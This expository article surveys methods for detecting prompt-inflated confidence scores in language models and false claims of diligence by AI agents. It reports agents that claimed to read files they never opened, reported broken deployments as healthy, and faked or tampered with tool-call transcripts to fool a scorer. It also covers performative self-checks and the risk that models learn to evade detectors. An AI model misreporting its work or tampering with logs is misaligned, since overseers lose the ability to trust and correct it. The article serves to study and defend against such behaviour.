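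Inflation is harder to detect when scores are already near the top of the scale. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 scores were 90 or higher. The models could also answer or pass, gaining 1 point for a right answer, losing 2 for a wrong one and getting 0 for a pass. Under these rules, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that acted on a stated 90% would always answer. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more. Letting models pass could reveal the effect of a leading prompt when the scores have little room to rise.

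### How many questions the test needs

A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. Because the test compares each question with itself, the number of questions needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the average change the test should be able to detect and σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the changes from question to question.

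| Change to detect | Spread | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence rises by 4 points | 15 points | about 110 |
| Accuracy changes by 4 points, with 10% of answers flipping | 32 points | about 490 |
| Confidence rises by 4 points more than accuracy | 35 points | about 600 |
| Praise raises confidence by 1.5 points more than an irrelevant remark | 15 points | about 785 |

Accuracy needs more questions because on any one question it can only rise by 100 points, fall by 100 points or stay the same. If 7% of answers go from wrong to right and 3% go from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 4 points, but the changes on individual questions have a spread of about 32 points. The third row combines both sources of spread and assumes that changes in confidence and accuracy are unrelated. The last row uses the difference that Zhang and colleagues measured between praise and irrelevant remarks.

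A small test can therefore detect a rise in confidence without showing whether accuracy rose to match. With 110 questions, the company would detect a 4-point rise in confidence four times out of five, but a 4-point rise in accuracy only about one time in four. It might then report that confidence rose "with no significant change in accuracy" when accuracy had risen by just as much.

The spreads of 15 points and 10% are assumptions, and a pilot with about 50 questions would give better estimates. If 20% of answers flipped rather than 10%, the test of accuracy would need about 980 questions. Zhang and colleagues checked their sample size by drawing 500 random sets of 200 questions from larger pools. Half of the estimates, which included accuracy, calibration and correlations, were off by more than about 0.025. For accuracy, that is 2.5 points, more than half of a 4-point change.

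The company could avoid this problem by collecting each answer once, under the neutral prompt, and then asking in three ways for a confidence score on that answer. Accuracy cannot change between the three, so 110 questions are enough. Giving a model its own earlier answer seems to change its score very little, since Kim and Kang found average changes of at most 0.022. But this design misses any effect of the leading phrase on the answer itself.

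### Comparing stated confidence with internal signals

The paired test measures a prompt's average effect, but it requires known answers and cannot show whether the score on a particular answer is too high. An internal signal can help with both problems, especially if researchers measure it under the neutral prompt and the leading one. If stated confidence rises while the internal signal stays level, the leading prompt may have inflated it.

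**Answer-token probability** takes the least extra computation of any signal where the provider exposes it, because the model already computes it while writing the answer. It can reveal answers that the model rates at 90% but gave a low probability. This is most useful when stated scores barely vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and that the entropy of their token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did.

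Token probabilities don't help detect inflated confidence when they correlate weakly with correctness. *Resisting Correction* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.035 between the two in a 3-billion-parameter base model over 2,000 samples. Token probability also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang compared it with stated confidence in 20 combinations of model and dataset, and in eight of them, changing the prompt reversed which signal was better calibrated.

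**Semantic entropy** requires several sampled answers but no access to the model's internals. It detects cases where the model states 90% confidence but gives different answers when asked again. It can miss many mistakes that the model repeats consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the model usually repeated its answer whether it was right or wrong. The AUROC was 0.58, barely above guessing, whereas activation probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

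**P(True)** is the probability a model gives the word "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. When those probabilities are unavailable, repeated verdicts can be used instead. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes both versions. P(True) can expose answers that the model rejects on review, but it is a weak check on inflation because it is also a reply to a question, so cues in the conversation can affect it too. For example, it rises when an answer appears in the model's own turn, and sometimes after a placebo hint.

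**Activation probes** can detect problems that the model's reply leaves out, but they need access to the network and a set of labelled examples. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected when a model was reasoning from a corrupted earlier step, while the model's stated confidence worked only as a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible. According to the paper, a probe that identifies the model's state does not necessarily predict what the model will do.

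Probes often fail outside the domain they were trained on. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable benefit from probes trained on one kind of task, such as factual recall, and applied to another, such as mathematics. A probe may also respond to the question's wording instead of the model's computation. To test this, Ghosh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words alone. On factual questions, it matched or beat the probe in 9 of 11 cases at the earliest layer where the probe worked, although probes on later layers generally did better. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a similar baseline did little better than guessing on TriviaQA, so the problem depends on the task and on what the probe predicts.

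A steady internal signal can still be inaccurate. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly three models' activations responded to a small disturbance. A prompt asking for self-criticism weakened the response in all three, but the response hardly differed between confident errors and correct answers.

### Four regimes and what to do in each

Based on their results, Zhang and colleagues distinguish four regimes in their advice on using stated confidence to filter answers or decide when a model should abstain.

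| Regime | How to recognise it | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed scores | Scores sit near 9 or 10 out of 10, or hardly vary | Do not use them for fine distinctions between answers |
| High stated confidence, weak internal confidence | The stated score is far above answer-token probability | Flag the answer, abstain, rank it again or sample more answers |
| Varied scores that pass a check | On held-out questions, scores rise with correctness or internal confidence | Use them to rank or weight answers, not as probabilities |
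| Shifts caused by the prompt | Tone or framing raises scores but not their association with the internal signal | Treat the rise as inflation, not as better reliability |

Some researchers consider a mismatch between a model's stated and internal confidence the most useful sign of inflation when the model's probabilities are available. When they are not, the researchers advise checking stated scores on held-out questions from the same task. Scores that have collapsed or that change with the prompt should not be used to decide when a model abstains.

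The regimes can overlap. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the average score under praise was 8.8 out of 10, which is both a shift caused by the prompt and close to the collapsed regime. The table sets no exact thresholds, so each user has to decide how large a gap counts as a mismatch. The mismatch check will miss many errors by instruction-tuned models, because their token probabilities are often close to 1 even when the answer is wrong.

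The criterion for inflation can also misclassify a justified rise in stated confidence. Suppose a prompt leads a model to work through each problem, and both accuracy and stated confidence rise by 8 points on every type of question. The association between stated confidence and token probability might not change, so the rise would count as inflation according to the table. The paired test avoids this error because it compares the rise in confidence with the change in accuracy.

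### Methods that need only the model's replies

Most users of commercial models cannot see probabilities or activations. The simplest alternative is to ask the same question several times in new conversations and count how often the answers agree. Ghosh and colleagues compared this with stated confidence and a probe on 842 questions, after recalibrating all three signals. They used the Brier score, a squared error that splits into three parts:

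$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the scores sort answers into groups with different accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of correct answers.

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE (0.037, against 0.050 for the probe and 0.070 for agreement) but the worst Brier score (0.171, against 0.152 for the probe and 0.147 for agreement). After recalibration, its scores clustered near the overall accuracy of 28%, so they did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Agreement among ten answers had twice the resolution of stated confidence but took about ten times as much compute.

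Like semantic entropy, agreement between replies can miss errors that the model repeats consistently, and a leading prompt could make this worse. If the prompt hints at an answer, all ten replies might agree with the hint, so it is safer to sample them under the neutral prompt.

Another method checks whether a model's scores are consistent with each other. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, have the model produce rival answers to a question and rate each one in a separate prompt. If it gives 90% to 1921 as the year of a treaty, 70% to 1922 and 40% to 1923, the scores add up to 200%, although at most one year can be right. Dividing by the total reduces the 90% to 45%:

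$$f_{\text{adjusted}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} f(c)\,w(c)\bigr)}$$

Here f is the confidence the model gives an answer, c₀ is its main answer and the sum runs over the rivals c. The weight w(c) is smaller for rivals that duplicate each other or do not contradict the main answer. The method scores each answer in a separate prompt because a model that sees all the rivals together can use arithmetic to make the scores add up to 100%. The complete method, DINCO, averages the adjusted score with the agreement among repeated answers.

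The table compares methods with a budget of about ten calls per question where a method needs several. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Method | Needs probabilities? | Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA | GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Yes | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.547 / 0.644 |
| Probability of the whole answer | Yes | 0.149 / 0.819 | 0.263 / 0.800 |
| Several guesses, each with a stated probability | No | 0.341 / 0.604 | 0.338 / 0.632 |
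| Agreement among repeated answers | No | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.220 / 0.750 |
| DINCO | Yes | 0.097 / 0.879 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
| DINCO without probabilities | No | – | 0.161 / 0.605 |

DINCO was the best calibrated in both columns, and on TriviaQA it stayed ahead of simple agreement even when agreement used 100 sampled answers instead of ten. But the version of DINCO for users without access to probabilities was much worse than agreement at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.605 against 0.750). Repeating the question is therefore still better for deciding which answers to check first.

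DINCO could also help detect inflation when nobody knows the right answers. If a leading prompt raised a model's total confidence across a set of incompatible answers from 120% to 180%, that would be evidence that the prompt had made the model more likely to accept any of them. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that totals tended to be higher on questions the model got wrong, but they did not test praise or leading questions.

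Recalibration uses held-out questions with known answers to measure how often the model is right when it states 90%, and then replaces the 90% with that figure. It can correct a constant bias, but not a new one that a prompt introduces. Suppose that under a neutral prompt, answers scored at 90% are right 75% of the time and answers scored at 80% are right 65% of the time. If a leading prompt pushes the second group up to 90%, recalibration will report 75% for answers that are still right only 65% of the time. Kim and Kang therefore advise setting any threshold with the prompt that will be in place when people use the score.

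A developer can test for inflation by fitting a correction to the model's confidence scores under a neutral prompt, then applying it to scores collected under a leading prompt. If the corrected scores match accuracy under the neutral prompt but exceed it under the leading one, the leading prompt has inflated the model's stated confidence.

### Signals that hold up when the wording changes

A detector is more useful if harmless rewording does not set it off. Xia and colleagues compared several signals on robustness to rewording, where 1 is perfectly steady, and on sensitivity, which is how much more the score changes between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. These are the results for PopQA, averaged over 11 models.

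| Signal | Robustness | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Probe on the question, before any answer | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

Stated confidence was the most robust of these signals and the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe on the answer separated them best but was the least robust. The same two signals were at the extremes on SciQ. High robustness is therefore not a reason to trust a signal, since a score that stays near 95% whether the answer is right or wrong is also robust.

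This also explains an apparent conflict with Ghosh and colleagues, who found stated confidence unstable. They asked for it as a number, as one of five labels and as a choice to answer or pass. The rank correlations between these formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, far below the minimum of 0.60 they had set in advance. These formats differ more from one another than Xia and colleagues' rewordings do, but scores that barely vary can also have almost no correlation, because the little variation that remains may be noise.

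Other results are more favourable to stated confidence. *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on MMLU-Pro with five equivalent prompts per subject, and found that stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated and equally steady. A signal can also be steady under one harmless change but not another. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) turns a model's word probabilities into calibrated probabilities over meanings. Paraphrasing the text left the results stable, but reordering the evidence sometimes did not. Someone testing a leading prompt on the supplier contracts should therefore keep the files in the same order.

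*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) provides a good example of a thorough test of rewording, with 30 paraphrases of each question, four versions of the instruction and several sampling settings. This requires hundreds of replies per question, so it suits research better than routine monitoring.

The methods published in 2026 include many signals of likely error, but apparently none designed specifically to detect confidence raised by a prompt. The closest is MTCal, the trained network that corrects confidence after persuasive messages. Another possibility is to monitor the parts of a network that produce high confidence scores. Zhao and colleagues repeated their search for these components in one 3-billion-parameter model with three other wordings of the request for confidence. Six to eight of the ten most important components were the same each time. If praise or a leading question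 also raises confidence through these components, their activity might reveal the inflation, but nobody has tested this.

### When the internal signal is wrong too

A mismatch between stated and internal confidence doesn't show which one is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the two were almost equally miscalibrated in instruction-tuned models, with an average ECE of 0.286 for answer-token probability and 0.287 for stated confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports that Gemma-3-4B answered 15.7% of questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.783 for stated confidence and 0.497 for token probability, so the internal signal was better calibrated but still poor.

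Question difficulty can also affect which signal is better calibrated. In Kim and Kang's experiments, token probability measured after the original prompt was better calibrated than stated confidence in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, but in none of those with accuracy below 50%. A comparison from one task therefore doesn't show which signal to trust on another.

An internal signal of confidence, such as token probability, can help detect inflation even if it is poorly calibrated, because inflation is a change. For example, a signal that is always 20 points too high can still show that internal confidence stayed the same while stated confidence rose. This works only if the leading prompt does not also change the signal, and token probability depends heavily on the prompt. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the probability of each answer after the same neutral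 prompt, whichever prompt produced the answer. If the answer is the same in both conditions, its measured probability is also the same, so any increase in the gap between the two measures comes from stated confidence. If the answer has changed, the measured probabilities show whether the new answer has more support than the old one.

Checking a small number of answers can show whether stated confidence or token probability is wrong. The company could take 40 questions on which the model states about 90% confidence and its token probability is about 50%, and check the answers by hand. If 35 are right, the stated confidence was about right and token probability was too low. If 21 are right, stated confidence was too high. With 40 questions, the margin of error is about 15 points at most, which is small enough to tell 50% from 90%. Showing that a prompt caused the overconfidence would still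 require a comparison with the neutral prompt, because the model might report 90% under any wording.

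## How to detect false claims of diligence

Researchers have to check a claim of diligence against the log of the work, because another statement from the model cannot verify it. An agent asked whether it really read all 40 supplier contracts may repeat a false claim or admit to a lapse that never happened, but the wording of the question does not affect the log.

A log is good evidence only if the agent cannot alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into agents that hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while under test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The software that runs the tools should therefore write the log itself, somewhere the agent's commands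 cannot reach.

### From log to verdict

To check an agent's report, a reviewer splits it into separate claims, finds the tool calls and results that bear on each one, and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or uncheckable. Suppose a smaller folder holds six contracts of 200 lines each, and the log contains five calls:

1. List the folder. The result gives six names: Bergen, Lisbon, Oslo, Porto, Riga and Turin.
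2. Open Bergen. The result contains all 200 lines.
3. Open Lisbon. The result contains all 200 lines.
4. Open Oslo. The result contains lines 1 to 100.
5. Search all six files for "early termination". The result contains one matching line each from Bergen, Lisbon and Turin.

The agent then writes: "I read all six contracts in full, searched each one for the phrase 'early termination' and double-checked the relevant clauses. Oslo, Porto and Riga do not allow it."

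| Claim | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Read all six in full | Two complete files, half of Oslo, one line of Turin, nothing from Porto or Riga | Contradicted |
| Searched each one for the phrase | A search that covered all six files | Supported |
| Double-checked the clauses | No second look at any file, but the text was still in the model's context | Uncheckable |
| Oslo, Porto and Riga do not allow it | No match for one phrase, though a clause could use other words | Goes beyond the log |

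The first sentence of the agent's report makes three claims, each with a different verdict, so a reviewer who judged the sentence as a whole would lose information. The reviewer can also see from the log that Porto, Riga, most of Turin and the second half of Oslo still need to be read.

The last claim is a finding rather than a claim of diligence, and the log does not contradict it. Yang and colleagues would still label it unfaithful. Their rule requires the evidence to match the scope, conditions and state that a claim describes, and a claim fails if it asserts identifiably more than the records establish. A missing test alone is not enough to fail a claim.

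The hard part is often checking that the evidence is about the same thing as the claim. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed for an older version, but the new one had not started. In another, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had imported the code without attaching the tooltip to the button. A reviewer of the contracts could make the same mistake by accepting a log entry for "Oslo" without noticing that the agent had opened last year's draft.

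### Unique lines and planted defects

Software can reach the verdict on "read all six in full" without any judgement by a model. Contracts from one company share a lot of standard wording, so a line that appears in several files does not show which file the agent saw. Smyth and colleagues therefore count only lines that appear in a single file:

$$\text{share of lines read} = \frac{\sum_f |U_f \cap R|}{\sum_f |U_f|}$$

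Here U_f is the set of lines found only in file f, and R is the set of lines that reached the model or any of its subagents in tool results. Suppose each of the six contracts has 80 unique lines, and the agent saw all 80 from Bergen, all 80 from Lisbon, 40 from Oslo and one from Turin. It then saw 201 of 480 lines, or 42%, although it saw lines from four of the six files.

The method can miss real reading. If the matching line in Turin were a standard clause that also appears in Bergen, Turin would count as untouched even though the model saw its text. A tool that rearranged line breaks while converting a document would cause the same problem on a larger scale. The count can also overstate diligence because, like any log entry, it cannot show whether a line affected the answer.

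Planted defects test whether reading made a difference. Before running any agents, Smyth and colleagues wrote a registry that described each defect and listed every file and line needed to identify it. They then checked that a model reported each defect when it reviewed only the relevant files, stopped reporting the defect once they removed the problem, and needed every listed file. They counted a defect as read only if all its listed lines had appeared in tool results. This is stricter than the rule for touching a file, since an agent might see only the first line of a file whose defect is on line 20.

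The line count is a useful measure, because agents reported most of the defects they had read and almost none of the others. However, about one defect in six went unreported although all the evidence was in the agent's context, and we cannot tell from the log whether the model overlooked the defect, thought it unimportant or left it out of the report.

Finding a planted defect does not prove a full review, since a well-chosen search can turn it up. A test with only a few defects is also weak. If an agent reads 28 of 40 contracts and one random contract contains a planted defect, the agent has a 70% chance of reading that contract. With three defects in different contracts, its chance of reading all three is still 33%, and with five it is 15%. A partial review will therefore often pass, although an agent may also fail by missing a defect in a contract it read. The line count reveals the unread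 contracts every time, so the two methods work best together.

### FaithDetector

Line counts work for claims about reading files, but agents make many other claims about their work. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, handles claims of any kind. It receives the agent's complete report and the preceding conversation and tool records. It picks out the checkable claims, compares them with the records and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with excerpts and reasons. The researchers instructed it to look for the types of error they had found in earlier reports. It does not see what happened after the report, so it cannot use a user's later complaint to judge a claim.

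For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they published.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
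| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall (share of unfaithful claims flagged) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector's lead of 12.64 points has a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49. The gain came mostly from finding more unfaithful claims. FaithDetector missed 63 of them, while the plain request missed 195.

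One report claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch, and the plain request did not. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards. The human annotators had accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

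The comparison does not show which part of FaithDetector helped, and a plain request to list every claim and check each in turn might have closed some of the gap. The researchers left out the hardest claims, those the records could not settle. The score covers all claims about work and its results, and diligence claims were probably a small part of them. The sessions came from public software projects, so results may differ elsewhere.

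False alarms would matter more where unfaithful claims are rarer. About one claim in five was unfaithful in this sample. If only one in fifty were unfaithful and the error rates stayed the same, FaithDetector would raise about 174 correct flags and 220 false ones per 10,000 claims, so most flags would be wrong. Yang and colleagues recommend using FaithDetector to support human reviewers, not replace them.

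### Claim-to-evidence ledgers

A reviewer who receives a verdict still needs to find the evidence behind it, which in a long session can take more time than the original task. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside an agent and maps the agent's claims to the log. The map's lowest level consists of trace records, which software copies directly from the session. A model then groups related records into evidence nodes, such as a command and its output, and groups those nodes into phases such as inspecting, executing and validating. Labelled links connect the pieces. For example, "supports" links a finding to the claim it justifies, and "checked_by" links a change to its test.

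A reviewer starts from a claim and follows the links in a map back to the files and commands. In one demonstration, a coding agent added a function to a software library and reported at the end that its tests passed. The map showed that the first version had passed its own tests before the agent considered how to handle missing inputs, and that a second patch and test covered that case. The final code and status message do not show which test supports which behaviour.

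Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions but do not measure how often its links are right. The trace records are mechanical, but a model decides how to group them and which evidence supports which claim. Those choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so the interface keeps the original records visible. A missing link would be the most useful result for someone checking the agent's claim to have read all 40 contracts, but it could mean either that the agent skipped the file or that the model that built the map overlooked the record.

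*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) applies a similar idea to writing. Each claim enters the ledger with a packet of evidence. The adjudicator assigns one relation between the claim and the evidence, then decides how the author should review the claim. This keeps the judgement narrow, but the result depends on whether the packet contains the right evidence.

### Misleading tool output and mistaken judges

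A verifier that reads an accurate log can still approve a false claim if a tool's output misdescribed what the tool did. *Who Verifies the Tools?* examines a research assistant for a historical archive. When the assistant searched for documents from 1920, the tool returned 20 of the 4,772 matches, the most it could return, under the heading "Found 20 document(s)". The false claim that the archive held exactly 20 such documents was therefore consistent with the log.

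The study tested verifiers by pairing fixed false answers with two versions of the tool's output, one that omitted the tool's limits and one that stated them. Three verifying models judged each answer. For answers about the extent of a search, the number of results and estimated values, they accepted all 90 when the output omitted the limits and rejected all 90 when it stated them. For a fourth kind of error, in which an answer confused two numbering systems, acceptance fell only from 18 of 30 to 14 of 30.

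In another test, two verifiers checked each of 46 false answers that agents had actually written. The table shows how many of the 92 verdicts accepted the false answer.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 | 56 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 | 0 |

The verifiers rejected every false answer only when they were given the missing facts and asked about correctness. In ordinary use they would seldom have those facts, so the better remedy is to make tools report what they searched, whether they cut the results short, and which values are estimates. The study includes a prompt that a coding agent can use to look for such omissions. In the archive's own software, the agent found twelve omissions that the researcher had not catalogued.

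Signed receipts for tool calls, another proposed safeguard, would not solve this problem because a receipt remains valid even when the underlying data is wrong. Counting unique lines is less vulnerable because the software compares the tool's output with the original files. If a tool silently returned half of the Oslo contract, the missing lines would lower the count.

Verifying models also make mistakes. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had one model write programs and another, Claude Opus 4.8, help score them. One task was to merge overlapping intervals. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 received high scores although they failed hidden tests. The winning program wrongly merged intervals that did not touch, such as 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. The judge found the line responsible, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score.

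Gozel then had the judge solve each task before comparing the programs with its own solution. On the interval task, the number of wrongly rewarded programs fell to zero in both runs. On a task about reading durations, where the judge's own solution was wrong, the number rose from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrongly rewarded a program only four times in 96 on the interval task, which it could solve reliably. A judge's size was therefore a poor guide to its reliability, but a few trial attempts at each task predicted where solving it first would help.

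These judgements were about code, but the lesson probably applies to claims of diligence too. Anyone using a model to check claims against logs can first test it on logs with known verdicts, including some where a tool cut its output short. It also helps to give the model a narrower task. The judge in OverclaimBench, for example, never saw the transcript, so it could not misread a confusing log.

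### Sending the agent back to check

A detected gap can also be fixed before the user sees the answer. Bronder tested an automatic rule for this on the table tasks with one missing value. When the model declared a candidate "established" without looking the value up, a separate program tried every possible value. If the correct answer depended on the value, the claim was unsupported, and the model was given the missing evidence and allowed to answer again.

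In 64 tasks that needed the lookup, the rule flagged 21 answers, of which ten were wrong and eleven were right by luck. Given the evidence, the model corrected all ten and kept all eleven, which raised the number of correct answers from 54 to 64 and the number of supported ones from 43 to 64. The rule tested only whether the visible evidence was sufficient, so it could be applied without knowing the right answer. A rule that flagged only wrong answers would have left the eleven lucky guesses unsupported.

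The tasks were artificial, with tables small enough for a program to work out every possibility. The study also included 32 tasks in which the model already had enough evidence, and its answers to all of them stayed correct. But 30 of these had redundant evidence by design, so they hardly test how often the rule would fire unnecessarily in ordinary work.

A similar rule for file reviews would be simpler, because software could compare the folder with the log and send the agent the names of the 12 contracts it had not opened. Naming them probably matters, since extra turns without information did not correct the unsupported claims in Bronder's study. Yang and colleagues suggest returning such discrepancies to the agent while it works, but have not tested whether this makes its reports more accurate. They warn against using detectors in training, because the model may learn to evade an imperfect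 detector.

### Checks that leave no log

All these methods depend on actions that leave a trace. If a model only reasons, a claim such as "I checked the arithmetic twice" can be compared with nothing but the reasoning text, and some commercial systems show users just a summary of that text.

Models can easily produce text that looks like a careful check. Yin (2026), in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, gave models flawed reports to evaluate. In one, an app's makers claimed high satisfaction based on a survey answered by 0.32% of users, most of them daily users. One prompt asked for a conclusion. Another set out a seven-step protocol that included predicting a result, auditing the data and verifying it independently. All 60 of the four larger models' replies to the protocol had a section on predictions or on the limits of the conclusion, while none of their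 60 replies to the plain prompt did. In each group, the models carried out a check that met the study's criterion in only one reply.

This is close to prompt-induced inflation of diligence, although a heading is not quite a claim to have checked something. The evidence is thin. It covers three tasks and one family of older models, and the two AI raters initially disagreed about the protocol replies, with one finding six real checks and the other finding one. The criterion was also imperfect, because a reply could meet it with a miscalculated interval that ignored the survey's bias, or fail it despite giving useful criticism.

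Reasoning models often write phrases such as "let me double-check" unprompted. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) examined what eight of these models did after reaching a first answer to mathematics problems. More than 90% of the later reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The reflections made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang et al., 2026) found that 85% to 95% of four models' checks on intermediate steps merely confirmed the earlier result.

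These figures do not show that the checks were fake. A genuine check of a correct result also changes nothing, and a model that is usually right will usually confirm its work. A better test is to alter the check and see whether the answer responds. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, changed the numbers in one reasoning step at a time and measured how far the probability of the model's final answer moved:

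$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\bigr)$$

Each Δ measures how much step s changes that probability, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers altered too. The second condition matters because a useful step can look unnecessary when the earlier ones already contain the answer. If changing a step moves the probability by 0.02 in the first condition and 0.30 in the second, its score is 0.16. Zhao, Sun and colleagues call steps with scores of 0.005 or less decorative. On a set of mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by the model Kimi K2.6 were decorative.

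Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier reasoning, and the model gave a wrong answer even though its later check was correct. Adjusting the model's activations to make it use such checks recovered at most about 51% of these cases. But most decorative steps were ordinary calculations, and the researchers describe their score as an approximate probe that focuses on mathematics.

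Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used a model's activations to estimate when it had settled on an answer. In 314 cases where the model kept reasoning after that point, the answer never changed during the extra steps. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers selected steps at which their measure of commitment barely moved. Stronger evidence comes from replacing the text of such steps, which changed accuracy by only −0.002.

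*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, backtracking and "aha" moments appeared almost only in responses where activation probes detected large shifts in the model's expected answer. The paper concludes that these moments reflect real uncertainty. It also found that the models often settled on an answer long before their text showed it, especially on easy recall questions. The phrase "let me double-check" may therefore be a fair sign that a model was unsure at some point in its reasoning, but it is weak evidence that the check affected the answer.

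The practical solution for users is to ask for checks that leave a record. A model can run the arithmetic as code, or quote the clause it relied on so that software can search the contract for it. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) recommends logging a short summary of each check, with flags for an arithmetic mismatch, a broken constraint and a changed final answer. Software can set the last flag by comparing the answers before and after the check. If the model sets the other two, they are further claims about its own work that someone still has to verify.
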